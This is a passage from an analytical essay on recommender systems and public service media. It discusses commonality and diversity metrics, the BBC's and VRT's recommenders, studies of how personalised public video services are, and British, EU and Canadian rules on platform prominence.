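But the Jaccard index doesn't consider what people share. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), which simulates users with language models, also measures overlap this way and calls a high value "homogenization". It reports the variety within each user's list separately, because users can each narrow into a different niche. These simulations therefore treat as a possible harm something close to what Ferraro and colleagues want to encourage, provided that the works come from the right categories.

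A service could combine the two ideas by calculating the Jaccard index only for promoted works. In the example with two films, the index would be 1 if Amira and Ben have the same film and 0 if they have different ones. Reporting it next to commonality would show whether users who know a category also know any of the same works.

Alternatively, editors could choose fewer works. If a category contains one album, everyone who becomes familiar with the category has heard that album. With ten albums, two people could still have none in common, but this would happen much less often than with two thousand. The formula would not need to change, because the longer paper allows for editors who promote only part of a category. But editors would have more power, since they would be choosing individual works for the whole population, and it would be more important that they answer to value communities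 and the public.

Whether it is enough for people to see different works depends on the purpose. Ben's crime film and Amira's romance may serve equally well if the aim is for people to know something about West African life, but the two need to have seen the same film if the aim is for them to talk about it together. Even seeing the same film is not always enough, because members of a public in Warner's sense also need to know that others are watching, which neither commonality nor the Jaccard index can measure.

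### The user who gets nothing

System 1 scored zero because of Ben, and it would still score zero with a million other users who all saw both films. Ferraro and colleagues call this approach "very conservative" and defend it as a guard against systems that regularly leave out a category. The approach follows from universality, because a postal service that refuses to deliver to one village isn't universal, however good it is elsewhere.

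A score of zero is not very helpful to engineers, though, because a service that reaches 99 per cent of its users would get the same score as one that reaches nobody. Any large service also has users who listen only to recordings of rain to fall asleep, and it would be unreasonable to judge the whole system by whether they have come across Somali pop.

Ranking the entire catalogue avoids an exact zero, because every work then appears in every list, but the result is hardly better. If the first film by a woman is at rank 1,000 and γ is 0.5, the chance that Ben will get that far is about 1 in 10^301. In the logarithmic version of the metric he then contributes about −301, as much as 150 users whose familiarity is 0.01. The score would depend heavily on whether the film was at rank 1,000 or 2,000, although this makes no difference to Ben.

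One fix is to set a floor, so that no user's familiarity counts as less than, say, 0.00001. If 999 users have a familiarity of 0.1 and one has none, the geometric mean then falls by less than 1 per cent. This is much more reasonable, but the choice of floor determines how much an unserved user matters, which is more an ethical question than a technical one. A company could instead publish the share of users who meet at least a few works from each category. People outside the company would understand this figure more easily, and it would directly show how many users the service had missed. The company could also publish the figure by region or language, so that the total does not hide a small minority.

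### Starting points and repeated lists

The metric assumes that all users begin with the same knowledge of each category and see exactly one list. The longer paper calls these assumptions simplifications and leaves more realistic versions to later work.

The metric assumes that all users start out equally unfamiliar with the content, which is a strange assumption for culture. A listener who grew up with Somali music counts as unfamiliar with it unless the service recommends it to her again. Ferraro and colleagues can partly defend this because they want a shared experience, and she can share in it only if she hears the songs too. They acknowledge the risk of giving people with niche interests too much of what they already know.

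The metric could take previous knowledge into account. Suppose Carys already knows 80 per cent of a category and Dev knows none of it, and a new list would let each discover a quarter of what they don't know. Carys's familiarity becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 and Dev's becomes 0.25, so commonality is about 0.21. Letting Dev discover half instead of a quarter would double this figure, while doing the same for Carys would raise it by only 6 per cent. The revised metric would therefore favour recommending a category to the people who know it least, which seems right for intercultural communication. It would also give a service little reason to send new Somali songs to Somali listeners, so the service would need another measure to protect intracultural communication.

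The assumption of a single list matters because listeners become familiar with a category over time. One unfamiliar song in a weekly list of thirty is a small share, but it can add up to 52 different songs over a year. A service that repeated the same song every week would get the same weekly score as one that chose a new one each week, though the second would teach its listeners much more about the category. Adding up what each user has encountered over several months would solve this, and streaming services already have the necessary records.

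Recall also counts every work equally toward familiarity, although a listener probably learns more about the genre from the first highlife song she hears than from the fortieth. A version with diminishing returns would be more realistic and would reduce the penalty for large categories, because people can know something about music by women without hearing thousands of female artists.

### Testing the metric on people

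Companies can check an accuracy metric by seeing whether it predicts how many subscribers stay. The longer paper acknowledges that commonality has no such later outcome to check it against, and so relies more on conceptual argument. That is fair for the claim that shared culture is valuable, which no experiment could prove, but less convincing for familiarity, which researchers could test. They could show users different lists, ask a month later which artists they recognise and what they know about the genre, and see whether expected recall predicts the answers. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo used similar questions in their study of electronic music.

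Jannach and colleagues mention commonality in one sentence of a survey of recommenders that serve social goals, but their broader criticism applies to it. They looked at all 65 relevant papers on recommenders from three years of a leading information retrieval conference and found none based on a user study. They accept that tests on old data can reveal the properties of a set of recommendations, such as its diversity, and commonality in the strict sense is such a property. But they argue that benefits to society usually have to be assessed with real people over a long period. For commonality, that would mean finding out whether people who receive the promoted works play them, remember them and talk about them with others.

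## How public broadcasters have built recommenders

Public broadcasters are well placed to test recommendations on real people because they have millions of users and a duty to serve them all. They also already accept that universality and diversity apply to them. If these principles are clear enough to guide anyone who builds a recommender, the broadcasters' systems should show it.

### Early proposals

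James Bennett, a media scholar, noticed that his five-year-old son's Netflix home page had become a wall of pink and purple shows about princesses. In his chapter in the collection by Freedman and Goblot, Bennett doesn't object to the shows themselves, and says he would worry just as much about a wall of robot battles. Occasionally he made the boy watch CBeebies, the BBC's channel for young children. The boy protested, then enjoyed programmes he would not have picked. Bennett wanted a public service algorithm to widen people's viewing in a similar way, and proposed four measures of success to use instead of total views:

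- how often people watch something outside their usual range, such as a *Top Gear* fan who tries a programme about fossil fuels
- how diverse the audience is for programmes that people share
- how well the service introduces people to other forms, such as games and virtual reality
- how well it connects people with public resources elsewhere, such as a local library or the Science Museum

Bennett's measure of shared programmes comes closest to the commonality metric, but it starts from a programme and its audience instead of users' lists. It would need a minimum audience, because otherwise a programme with ten viewers from ten different backgrounds would get a perfect score. With that condition, it would show whether people from different backgrounds watched the same programme, which the commonality metric cannot show.

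Other early proposals were better at identifying problems than at solving them. In *Algorithms and Public Service Media*, Sørensen and Hutchinson (2018) asked whether a broadcaster's recommender should help users manage their own viewing, get the broadcaster's programmes seen, or enlighten people, and which aim should come first if it should do all three. The same year, the position paper *The Case for Public Service Recommender Algorithms* (2018) described the guidance on personalisation as "vague and not sufficient to drive implementation". Even so, the BBC's director of radio and education, James Purnell, said that the new audio app BBC Sounds would "pop your bubble", as Kelly (2019) recounts in *Bursting the Filter Bubble*. To check that promise, the BBC would have to measure how narrow people's listening was before and after they used the app.

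### The same values, different conclusions

Van den Bulck and Moe compared public broadcasters' strategies using documents, an online survey and interviews, and studied VRT in Flanders and NRK in Norway in depth. Most of the broadcasters already personalised their services, both explicitly, by letting users state preferences, and implicitly, by inferring preferences from behaviour. But they disagreed about whether personalisation strengthened or threatened universality.

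Van den Bulck and Moe traced the differences to each organisation's history and to how its staff understood technology. This suggests that the principle of universality did not by itself determine how broadcasters approached personalisation. A broadcaster that takes universality to mean universal appeal can see personalisation as a help, while one that takes it to mean commonality has more reason to worry. They also found that policies concentrated on news and information, although personalisation can conflict with universality in drama and entertainment too.

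The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022) examined the people who build recommenders, through interviews with 11 BBC staff from editorial, product and engineering teams and representatives of six other European broadcasters. The institute studies the social effects of data and AI. The BBC was a partner in the project, so this was not an independent audit.

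The interviewees cared less than a commercial company would about maximising the time people spent, and more about reaching varied audiences and being useful to all members of society. But an engineer must decide what counts as useful to society before optimising for it. The institute concluded that broadcasters would struggle to build effective recommenders until they were clear about their own purpose, and its first recommendation was to define public service value for the digital age. Dutch practitioners in a later study similarly disagreed about what diversity meant.

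Poor metadata was a more mundane obstacle. Interviewees repeatedly told the institute that their metadata, the labels describing a programme's subject, genre and makers, was inconsistent. Collaborative filtering works without labels, but a recommender can't balance arts against sport unless someone has labelled the programmes. Poor metadata therefore hinders diversity more than it hinders ordinary personalisation.

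### How the BBC builds and checks a recommender

The fullest account of the BBC's method comes from the team that does the work. Piscopo, McGovern and colleagues (2024), in *Recommenders with Values*, describe how data scientists, editors and product managers develop a new system:

1. Data scientists compare several models on old data, using accuracy measures such as NDCG and checking how much of the catalogue each model recommends.
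2. They choose a model together with editors and product managers, who decide, for example, whether higher accuracy is worth recommending a smaller part of the catalogue.
3. Editors compile a list of difficult items, such as programmes with political, legal or distressing content, and the data scientists feed it to a prototype.
4. Editors rate each recommendation on a scale and add comments. The data scientists adjust the system until the ratings reach a set level.
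5. The system has to stay above a quality threshold for several weeks in a row before the public sees it.

On the live service, software picks candidates from the catalogue, ranks them, and applies what the BBC calls business rules. These rules can promote some programmes, block old ones, or hold back programmes about suicide or eating disorders unless they are highly relevant.

*Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025), based on interviews with 16 people at the BBC and VRT in 2024, describes how editors and software fill the home page of iPlayer, the BBC's video service. Editors decide the order of the rows and fill many of them by hand. Software alone fills only a few, such as "Recommended for you". In others, such as "New and Trending", editors choose the programmes and software orders them for each user based on what that person has watched.

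"New and Trending" gives everyone the same programmes, but the order can differ, and people see only the start of a long row. In the reading model behind the commonality metric, a user who looks at five programmes on average is certain to see the first and has about a 9 per cent chance of reaching the twelfth. If the software puts an arts documentary first for Amira and twelfth for Ben, Ben will probably not see it.

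The BBC's editors check recommendations thoroughly for harm. An editor who looks at a list will notice an embarrassing pairing, such as a comedy about funerals beside a report on a fatal accident. But editors rate individual recommendations, so they can't tell whether any two users receive something in common. Accuracy metrics have the same limitation because they are also calculated one list at a time.

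Piscopo and colleagues report that they had no established metrics for public service values and still judged live systems by click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click on. They also write that the BBC's duty to serve everyone in the country "is not a problem we have good solutions for". So the BBC had built its rules about harm into software but had no comparable way to build in universality.

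In its March 2024 strategy, the BBC promised algorithms that would introduce people to different types of content. Its chief product officer told Iordache and colleagues that the system should first find out what users like and make sure they get it. Once the BBC had "earned our place", it could start to show them other things. This order is sensible for someone opening iPlayer for the first time, but a person who visits twice a month to watch one crime serial may never reach the second stage, and such people arguably most need their viewing broadened.

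### VRT and the taste score

VRT's 2021–2025 contract with the Flemish government required it to develop a recommender that broadened people's tastes, and to keep assessing it. VRT relaunched its video service as VRT MAX in 2022 and created a "taste score" to measure whether people's tastes broadened.

Editors divide programmes into six categories, mostly by genre. A user who watches only one category scores 0, and one who spreads their viewing evenly over all six scores 100. If the score is Shannon entropy as a percentage of its maximum for six categories, a user who splits their viewing equally between two categories scores 39, and one who splits it equally among three scores 61.

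Editors at VRT MAX also sort programmes by how to promote them:

- Hero content is what they think matters to the general Flemish public. They put it in the banner at the top of the home page. Since October 2024 software has adapted the banner to the time of day and the user's device.
- Targeted content is for a particular group or need. Editors define the target, and algorithms do most of the distribution.
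- Inventory content, such as news and long-running soaps, gets no promotion because people already know where to find it.

VRT MAX uses collaborative filtering to select programmes for individual users, and a taste-broadening algorithm to suggest programmes from other categories that are still close to their preferences. In early 2024 editors and algorithms each controlled roughly half of the service. The editors' share then grew, and its manager asked to double the curation team of about ten people.

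Between September and December 2022, the taste score doubled among users who had begun with a low one. This is weak evidence that the algorithm worked, although the Flemish media regulator counted it as a clear success. Suppose Dev always divides his viewing equally between drama and sport, but has watched only two programmes so far. There is an even chance that both belong to the same category, which would give him a score of 0. By December he has watched twenty programmes and scores close to 39, although his taste has not changed. A group selected for low scores will contain many people like Dev. VRT could have ruled out this explanation by withholding the algorithm from some low scorers and comparing the two groups.

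The regulator also noted that editors' choices had contributed to the rise, and VRT acknowledged that scores vary over the year. Even if the score did double, the change might be small, since a move from 6 to 12 would still leave someone watching almost entirely one category.

The taste score measures how varied each person's viewing is, so Carys and Ben could both score 100 without having watched any of the same programmes. They could also score highly without seeing anything by or about a minority, because the categories are so broad. Still, VRT went further than the BBC had by 2024, because it chose a value, turned it into a number and gave engineers a reason to raise it.

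Staff can also come to treat a goal as finished once it has a metric. The manager of VRT MAX told Iordache and colleagues that data staff no longer talked much about taste-broadening, because it was in place and they had other priorities. Another VRT manager asked "when are we happy?", since it was unclear which measure of the service's performance mattered most. A director suggested that VRT could give a programme about how sport builds communities more weight than a football match, whereas the two currently count the same. Editors would then have to rate programmes for public value, which would make the system more ambitious but also easier to criticise as paternalistic.

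### How personal the services are

*Not That Personal* (2026) compares six public video services during one week in November 2023. On each service, researchers used one account to watch only crime drama, another to watch only documentaries and a third to watch only quiz and game shows. After several weeks of viewing, they compared each account's home page with that of an account with no viewing history.

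| Service | Personalisation | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|---|
| BBC iPlayer (Britain) | Strong | The banner and several rows changed to suit each account |
| DRTV (Denmark) | Medium | Eleven extra rows, but the crime and documentary accounts got many of the same ones |
| VRT MAX (Flanders) | Light | The three accounts shared a banner, which differed from the unused account's |
| RTBF Auvio (French-speaking Belgium) | Light | Little changed except rows for favourites and unfinished programmes |
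| RaiPlay (Italy) | Light | Every account got a row for people who had watched *Mare fuori*, which none of them had |
| TVP VOD (Poland) | Light | "Recommended for you" also appeared for the account that had watched nothing |

Even iPlayer was much less personalised than similar studies have found Netflix to be. The broadcasters' staff gave reasons including cost, poor metadata, small catalogues, data protection and reluctance to give up editorial control. Some of this restraint therefore came from principle and some from lack of money, and it is impossible to tell which from a home page alone. All six broadcasters planned to personalise more, and several have since changed their systems.

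A public broadcaster's home page can come to resemble those of its commercial rivals even with little personalisation. A 2025 policy brief from PSM-AP, a research project on public service media and platforms, reported that foreign productions filled 72 per cent of the most visible part of RTBF Auvio's home page, but only 10 per cent of prime time on RTBF's main television channel in the same week. Auvio barely personalised anything, so the difference came from editors, who were competing with global streaming services for a younger audience.

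### What iPlayer showed to a typical viewer

The study closest to an outside test of the BBC's system is *Behind the Screen* (Benest, Birchall and colleagues, 2025), which examined the video services of the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5. Benest and colleagues counted programmes about the arts, international issues, and religion or belief. They regard these genres, which the Media Act 2024 removed from the public service remit, as at risk.

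For the first three months of 2025 they ran four accounts on each service. They used three to watch only one of these genres each, and a fourth, "general" account to watch only what the home page promoted. They watched two programmes a week on each account. In April and May the researchers recorded every home page daily for six weeks and ranked the programmes by position and picture size. They also recorded the home page shown to users who had not signed in, which reflects the editors' choices without personalisation.

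Of the 100 most prominent programmes on iPlayer's unpersonalised page, 20 were about one of the three subjects. The accounts that watched these genres received more. The general account, which had followed the editors' suggestions, received only nine, and none in its top ten. The recommender responded to that account's viewing by showing it less of what the editors had originally promoted.

The study used only one account of each kind on each service, so the drop from 20 to nine could be partly chance, and a different choice of promoted programmes might have produced a different figure. Two of the groups behind the research also campaign for more arts and international programmes. But one would expect this result from a system that learns from viewing. Most promoted programmes are popular dramas and entertainment, so a viewer who accepts the promotions looks like someone who wants only those.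 On an old mixed channel, the same person would still have come across the occasional arts programme, however many they ignored.

The commercial broadcasters did worse, although they personalised very little. Channel 4's unpersonalised home page had five such programmes, Channel 5's had four and ITVX's had none. Even iPlayer's general account had nine. But the BBC has a larger catalogue, and Benest and colleagues estimate that it gave prominence to about 3 per cent of its programmes in these genres, compared with 2 per cent for Channels 4 and 5. Switching off personalisation would therefore achieve little where editors promote almost nothing from these genres.

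Search also depends on labels. When the researchers searched ITVX for "Islam", it returned 21 results, all with "island" in the title, including 13 episodes from the *Love Island* franchise. The service apparently searched only titles and matched the first four letters. iPlayer returned 11 results, eight of them relevant, although none had "Islam" in its title. A Muslim viewer could therefore have access to ITVX's whole catalogue and still find it very hard to discover a programme about her religion.

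### An antidote to the algorithm?

In September 2026 the BBC's director-general called for the BBC to be an "antidote to the algorithm". The phrase fits the rows that editors fill by hand, but it fits less well with the BBC's home page, which was the most personalised of the six public services in 2023. One could reply, roughly as Bennett proposed, that the antidote to a bad algorithm is a better one. In that case the BBC needs evidence that its algorithm behaves differently from a commercial one, which click-through rates cannot provide.

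The government's review of the BBC's charter, which expires at the end of 2027, is an opportunity to ask for better evidence. Iordache and colleagues found that British policy set no specific requirements for how public broadcasters use algorithms. In Flanders, VRT's contract for 2026–2030 still obliges it to use "algorithms and other tools" to guide people towards a diverse media experience. A similar duty in Britain would raise a fair concern about independence, because a government that could specify what a recommender promotes would have a new way to influence the BBC. The Flemish arrangement reduces this danger because the contract requires breadth but leaves the choice of categories to VRT's editors. The BBC could also publish its results each year and give researchers access to catalogue data, which Benest and colleagues had to collect from web pages for most services.

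BBC managers reply that a broadcaster can't serve people who don't watch it, and that people used to Netflix may leave a service that ignores their tastes. iPlayer's director told Iordache and colleagues that the BBC could look outdated and seem to be "trying too hard to push certain things". Spotify's podcast test lends this argument some support, since people listened more when recommendations were tailored to them, at least while the test lasted.

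There is less evidence from public broadcasting. The Ada Lovelace Institute noticed that nearly everyone it interviewed believed audiences wanted and expected personalisation, but it found little published research to support this. DRTV has weaker personalisation than iPlayer, yet it is among the most used streaming services in Denmark. Danish-language drama faces fewer rivals than English-language drama, so the comparison is imperfect, but DRTV's success shows that a public service can be popular without closely copying Netflix.

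Even if personalisation keeps people watching, that justifies only as much personalisation as is needed to keep them. Universality includes range and shared experience as well as reach. A broadcaster can personalise most of the page and still show everyone the same banner, as VRT MAX did for all three test accounts in 2023. iPlayer personalised its banner, where viewers would be most likely to notice a shared programme.

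The BBC could test a shared banner by showing a random half of its users the same few programmes at the top of the page for six months, while the other half kept their personal banners. It would then compare how many people in each half kept coming back, how varied their viewing was, and how many had watched the same programmes. If the shared banner drove away many viewers, the managers' reply would be much stronger. If it drove away hardly any, reach would no longer be a good reason to personalise the most visible part of the page.

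## What the principles would require of commercial platforms

A government can require the BBC to test a shared banner when it renews the charter, but it has no comparable power over YouTube or Spotify. DCMS's *Watch this space* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Culture, Media and Sport, calls the exchange of programme quotas for prominent places in the channel guide a "compact". Those places are losing value as viewers move online. The commercial public service broadcasters earned about £1.7 billion from advertising in 2024, over £700 million less in real terms than in 2018, and DCMS fears that some may not renew their licences.

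Spotify has no part in this bargain, because it receives no licence fee, needs no broadcasting frequency and has no reserved place in a channel guide. It benefits from copyright law and public roads, but so does every business. Any special duty on a private platform therefore needs a different justification.

### Scale as a reason for duties

The usual justification for applying these principles to commercial platforms is the platforms' size. In the third quarter of 2025, YouTube and the BBC each had 19 per cent of the video viewing in Britain that DCMS could identify. In 2024, people aged 16 to 24 spent 74 per cent of their video time at home on streaming services and video platforms, and 9 per cent on live television. An app that recommends only folk music does little harm, because its users can easily hear other music elsewhere. But a company that selects much of what a whole population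 sees also affects people who never agreed to its terms, such as musicians and its users' neighbours.

Scale also creates a new kind of scarcity at the top of a home page, because people look at only a few items. Broadcast frequencies were scarce because signals interfere with one another, but they were a public resource, whereas YouTube built its own home page.

A platform's share of viewing is a poor guide to its influence, because someone who searches for a video would probably have watched it anyway. A fairer threshold for duties would be based only on plays that began with a recommendation, a figure that companies have but regulators generally don't.

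Another difficulty is that no single service determines what a society shares. A listener might hear Somali songs on the radio even if Spotify never recommends any. British law partly deals with this for broadcasters by requiring them to fulfil the public service remit together. If a regulator gave YouTube, TikTok and Netflix a single shared duty, each could wait for the others to act, so each would need duties of its own.

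Lawmakers already impose duties on private companies outside the compact. Parallel Parliament's *Broadcasting* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in January that the government was putting the Media Act's online rules into effect. These require certain television platforms to carry public service apps and display them prominently. Smart television makers, like other commercial platforms, get no licence fee. But the apps take up only a little space on a screen, whereas a rule for recommenders would affect the choice of individual works.

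### Editorial freedom, property and choice

A platform can claim the same freedom over its feed that a newspaper has over its front page. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed by its own standards. The majority left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to what users do.

YouTube's public defence makes it harder for the company to claim this freedom. In *The future of discovery*, Wheeldon (2026), writing as YouTube's head of public policy in Europe, says that videos succeed because they connect with an audience, "not because a gatekeeper chose them". If that is true, YouTube makes few editorial judgements for the law to protect. Claiming more would mean conceding that viewers are not the only ones who decide which videos succeed. The Freelance's *Defend public service broadcasters*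 (2026), from a branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, also denies that YouTube's algorithm amounts to "viewer choice".

The argument from property is simpler. YouTube pays for its servers and can use or sell the space on its pages, so a law that reserves some of that space takes something from it. Suppose a page shows ten videos and the law reserves one place. In the reading model behind the commonality metric, with γ = 0.9, first place gets about 15 per cent of the attention users give the ten videos, and tenth place about 6 per cent. Reserving first place could therefore take more than twice as much from YouTube and its creators as reserving tenth.

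Wheeldon is mainly concerned about the creators who would move down the page. He cites research that YouTube's creators added over £2.2 billion to British GDP in 2024 and supported 45,000 jobs. Those figures show that many people depend on YouTube, but they don't measure how much those people would lose. The principle of diversity supports his objection better. DCMS itself credits the new platforms with helping marginalised communities find audiences, so a rule that put six established broadcasters above a Somali singer's own channel could reduce source diversity.

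Prominence rules also raise the problem of independence from government. Tax Research UK's blog post *Is politics on YouTube to be censored* (2026) warns that any future government could use the same framework against voices it dislikes. The danger is greatest for news, but a government could also leave protest songs off a list of valuable culture. A regulator independent of ministers would reduce this risk but not remove it.

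### Voluntary change and compulsory reporting

Governments have four broad options, which differ in how far they limit a company's freedom:

- Voluntary adoption leaves each company to decide whether and how to apply the principles.
- Measurement and reporting requires a company to publish what its recommender does, but not to change it.
- Required prominence obliges a company to make certain works or services easier to find.
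- Public alternatives give people a service or catalogue that does not depend on the company.

Voluntary adoption has already produced some agreements. In January 2026 the BBC and YouTube announced that the BBC would make entertainment, news and children's programmes for the platform. Google, which owns YouTube, told Ofcom in a submission that it shares many of the values of public service media, particularly "universal access to information from trusted and diverse sources". That phrase covers access and source diversity but leaves out shared experience. The BBC deal concerns what YouTube carries, and YouTube can carry a programme without recommending it to many people.

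Commercial incentives limit how far platforms will follow public service principles voluntarily. In Spotify's playlist experiment, songs similar to a user's past listening got more plays. A company can also abandon a voluntary policy whenever it becomes expensive.

Compulsory reporting would interfere less with editorial freedom than requiring platforms to feature certain works prominently, because the company would still choose every recommendation. A large music service could publish, for each country, the share of users it reached with each category of work and how often two users received the same works. A regulator could consult the public and the relevant value communities about the categories. Legislators could use the reports to see whether there was a problem before passing a law.

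Reporting would cost money, mostly for labels, and a company could publish poor results without changing anything. The Media Reform Coalition (2025), a British campaign group, urged a parliamentary committee to examine stronger measures, including levies and public interest obligations for dominant technology companies. A levy could pay for new music by neglected artists, but it would not make anyone more likely to hear it.

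### Britain's green paper

DCMS published its green paper on 23 June 2026. The UK government's *Plans for prominence of trusted news sources on social media* presented the green paper mainly as a proposal about news, but the paper contains two proposals on prominence. For news, DCMS will explore a law requiring social media companies to make trustworthy sources easy to find. DCMS also asks whether video platforms should make all public service content prominent, including drama, comedy and children's programmes. It strongly prefers voluntary agreements for this wider range, but would consider legislation if they did not achieve enough.

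Ofcom's *Public service content should be findable on YouTube* had already recommended making public service content prominent on other companies' platforms. Press Gazette's *News publishers could be made prominent at top of YouTube* reported that the minister, Ian Murray, told journalists the government would first ask companies such as YouTube and Meta to make the changes for news voluntarily too. One such change would be to rank news publishers higher in search results for news.

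YouTube had objected to such rules in April, before the green paper appeared. In July it warned that it might have to recommend certain news channels over creators' videos, according to *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026). The proposals were not yet rules. DCMS had said it would settle its policy after the consultation, which closed on 31 August, and on 25 September *'Platforms Will Push Back'* (Taylor, 2026) still described compulsion as something the government "may" choose.

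The green paper brings commonality back into British media policy after it had almost disappeared for years. DCMS writes that individually curated feeds are "eroding the shared cultural and societal experiences" of traditional broadcasting. The evidence for this is mixed, since recommendations increased what iTunes users had in common but reduced it among Spotify's podcast listeners. The proposed remedy is to make public service content prominent, which platforms could do without restoring shared experiences. YouTube could, for example, recommend a BBC crime drama to Amira and an ITV football documentary to Ben. DCMS wants to set outcomes and let platforms decide how to reach them. If the outcome were total views of public service programmes, personalised recommendations would probably be the easiest way to reach it.

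Making a broadcaster prominent doesn't guarantee variety, since the broadcasters' own services give little space to arts, religious and international programmes. *Public service streaming platforms should promote public service content*, by IBT, a charity that campaigns for international programmes, reports that ITV's director of policy denied that ITVX was a public service platform. If ITV doesn't think its own service has to promote a wide range of genres, a rule that promotes ITV on YouTube is unlikely to bring that range to viewers there.

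DCMS also outlines a longer-term model in which public service status belongs to individual works instead of broadcasters. An independent creator's history documentary could then qualify for prominence, which would address much of YouTube's complaint about hand-picked organisations. The model would also suit recommenders, because they rank individual items. But users upload over 20 million videos to YouTube on an average day, and somebody would have to decide which ones qualify. Creators could apply for the status and appeal against refusals, although this would favour those who are good at completing applications.

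DCMS asks whether users should be able to switch off prominence for trustworthy news. The same option would make sense for cultural content, where the case for overriding users' choices is weaker because people do not need it in an emergency, as they may need news.

### National content in Canada and Europe

Canada and the European Union went further than Britain in regulating cultural content, but mostly to protect works based on where they come from. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 extended broadcasting law to services such as Netflix and Spotify, and set a policy goal that they promote and recommend Canadian programmes in English, French and Indigenous languages. The Act let the regulator, the CRTC, set conditions on discoverability, meaning how easily people come across works they were not looking for. However, it barred the CRTC from requiring a specific algorithm or source code.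 Because the regulator could still set targets, this limit protects a company's technical freedom more than its editorial freedom.

In 2024 the CRTC ordered larger streaming services to pay 5 per cent of their Canadian revenue into funds that support Canadian and Indigenous content, and several companies challenged the order in court. That money supports production rather than discoverability, which concerns what people encounter.

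The 2018 revision of the European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive required on-demand video services to give European works at least 30 per cent of their catalogues and to make them prominent. It also allowed member states to give prominence to media services of general interest, such as public broadcasters. Its preamble suggests that services could make European works prominent through, for example, a dedicated section that users can reach from the home page. A service could therefore meet the prominence requirement with a row of European films that Ben never opens, and could fill the 30 per cent entirely with crime series from three large countries.

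The directive covers video but not music services. In January 2024 the European Parliament called for new rules on music streaming, including measures to make European works more visible, but its resolution does not bind companies.

Britain's listed events rules come closest to protecting shared experience. They aim to ensure that everyone can watch major sporting events such as Wimbledon and the FA Cup Final live without a subscription, and DCMS intends to extend them to on-demand rights.

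| Rule or proposal | Shared experience | Diversity | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Act 2024, for television platforms | Everyone can easily find the same apps | Left to each broadcaster | Access to public broadcasters |
| British green paper, for video platforms | Only if users receive the same programmes | Depends on which programmes platforms promote | Visibility of public broadcasters |
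| Listed events | Yes, for major sport | No | Free access |
| EU directive of 2018 | Not required | A minimum share by origin, with no required mix of genres or minorities | European works |
| Canada's Act of 2023 | Not required | Includes French and Indigenous languages | Canadian works |

National content can still contribute to diversity. Most large platforms carry a lot of American work, so a Canadian quota adds other sources. The language provisions also partly support cultural citizenship. But a platform could meet a quota by playing a Canadian listener only Canadian pop, without introducing them to another culture. The rules also do little for minorities from other countries, such as Somali speakers in Toronto who want music from Mogadishu.

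A law that guaranteed commonality would have to be more intrusive than a quota. A quota lets a service decide which European films each person sees, but a duty to give everybody some of the same films would require a common list. Mixing the listed films with personal recommendations would be technically easy. But a government that chose the list, directly or through a regulator, would be deciding that a whole population should encounter certain works, which is hard to reconcile with editorial freedom. A law could instead require each large service to have its editors choose some shared works and to publish its reasons.

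### A right to a better recommender

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders more directly. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest ones must offer a version without profiling. Meese and Herbertson point out that this only lets users stay in a personalised system or opt out. If Ben opts out, he may get a list of popular videos. He would see more of the same videos as others who opt out, but not necessarily anything unfamiliar.

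Another possibility is an individual right to "constructive optimization", which Laurens Naudts, Natali Helberger, Michael Veale and Marijn Sax proposed in 2025 as a public interest approach to recommenders under the Act. This right would cover what a recommender is optimized for, as well as whether people can leave it. That is a real improvement on an off switch, which does nothing for people who want a better recommender.

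An individual right fits some of the principles better than others. It could help Ben get the jazz he asked for, or help Carys find more music in Welsh. It is less suited to commonality, because what Carys and Ben hear in common depends on both their recommendations. People can have individual rights to collective goods such as clean air, but someone still has to set the standard for everyone. Meese and Herbertson believe their survey of Australians would help put the right into practice by letting a national public influence what recommenders prioritise.

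The Act is also limited in scope, because it mainly covers services that host what other people upload, such as YouTube. A film service that licenses its own catalogue, such as Netflix, largely falls outside the recommender rules, although its choices matter just as much to the culture its subscribers share.

### What a recommender cannot recommend

Even a perfect ranking rule could rank only the works a service has, so Born and Diaz argue that reform has to include licensing, catalogues and the structure of the music industry. A service gets much of its music through agreements with large record companies. These agreements limit which songs it can recommend and affect what each one costs, so a service may earn more by recommending cheaper music. Similarly, in Spotify's Discovery Mode, artists and labels accept a lower royalty on some plays in exchange for a better chance of being recommended.

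A company can even improve its commonality score by removing films. In the earlier example, the West African category contained two films and both were at the top of Amira's list, which gave her a familiarity of 0.69. If the service licensed eight more West African films without changing her list, her familiarity would fall to 0.14, because the list would then include only two of the category's ten films. Any reporting duty should therefore cover the number of works in each category as well as how widely the service recommends them.

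Born and Diaz draw on David Hesmondhalgh and colleagues, who describe online music as two parallel oligopolies. Spotify, Apple, Google and Amazon dominate streaming in much of the world, and Tencent dominates it in China. A few large companies dominate recording. Born and Diaz think small labels are at a disadvantage because they have less bargaining power over licences and less marketing. They want regulation to support a wider range of producers and distributors, which they expect to bring more varied music.

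The link between concentration and variety is plausible but uncertain, and Born and Diaz accept that parts of their argument need more research. The sociologists Richard Peterson and David Berger found in 1975 that American hit songs had become more varied when more companies competed. But Paul Lopes found in 1992 that variety had survived later concentration, partly because the large companies worked with many smaller labels. The catalogue also limits film more than music. Independent musicians can usually get songs onto Spotify through a distributor, so their main difficulty is being heard, but a director cannot simply add a film to Netflix.

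Public alternatives could reduce dependence on these companies. Jay (2023), in *A Public Service Internet*, proposes public service as a remedy for platforms that promote whatever holds attention. Born and Diaz give the example of the Creative Archive, a BBC project of the 2000s inspired by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea of a creative commons. The BBC wanted to let people watch, hear and reuse material from its publicly funded archives without charge for non-commercial purposes. By 2005 it had partnered with the British Film Institute, Channel 4 and the Open University, which agreed to use a common licence.

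The project provoked fierce arguments about intellectual property and met some resistance from regulators. Its pilot ended in 2006, and the BBC never made it permanent. It shows that public institutions could agree on common terms, but not that a public catalogue could compete with Spotify. An archive consists mostly of older work, and record companies own most of the songs people already know.

A public catalogue might have more effect if commercial services could use it too. The Creative Archive's licence forbade commercial use, but under a different licence, a public body could pay musicians for recordings and let any service carry them at a low royalty. The works would then be cheap to recommend, so the same commercial pressure that Born and Diaz criticise would favour them. The public body would need to pay musicians fairly, or the arrangement would only make their work cheaper for the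 platforms.
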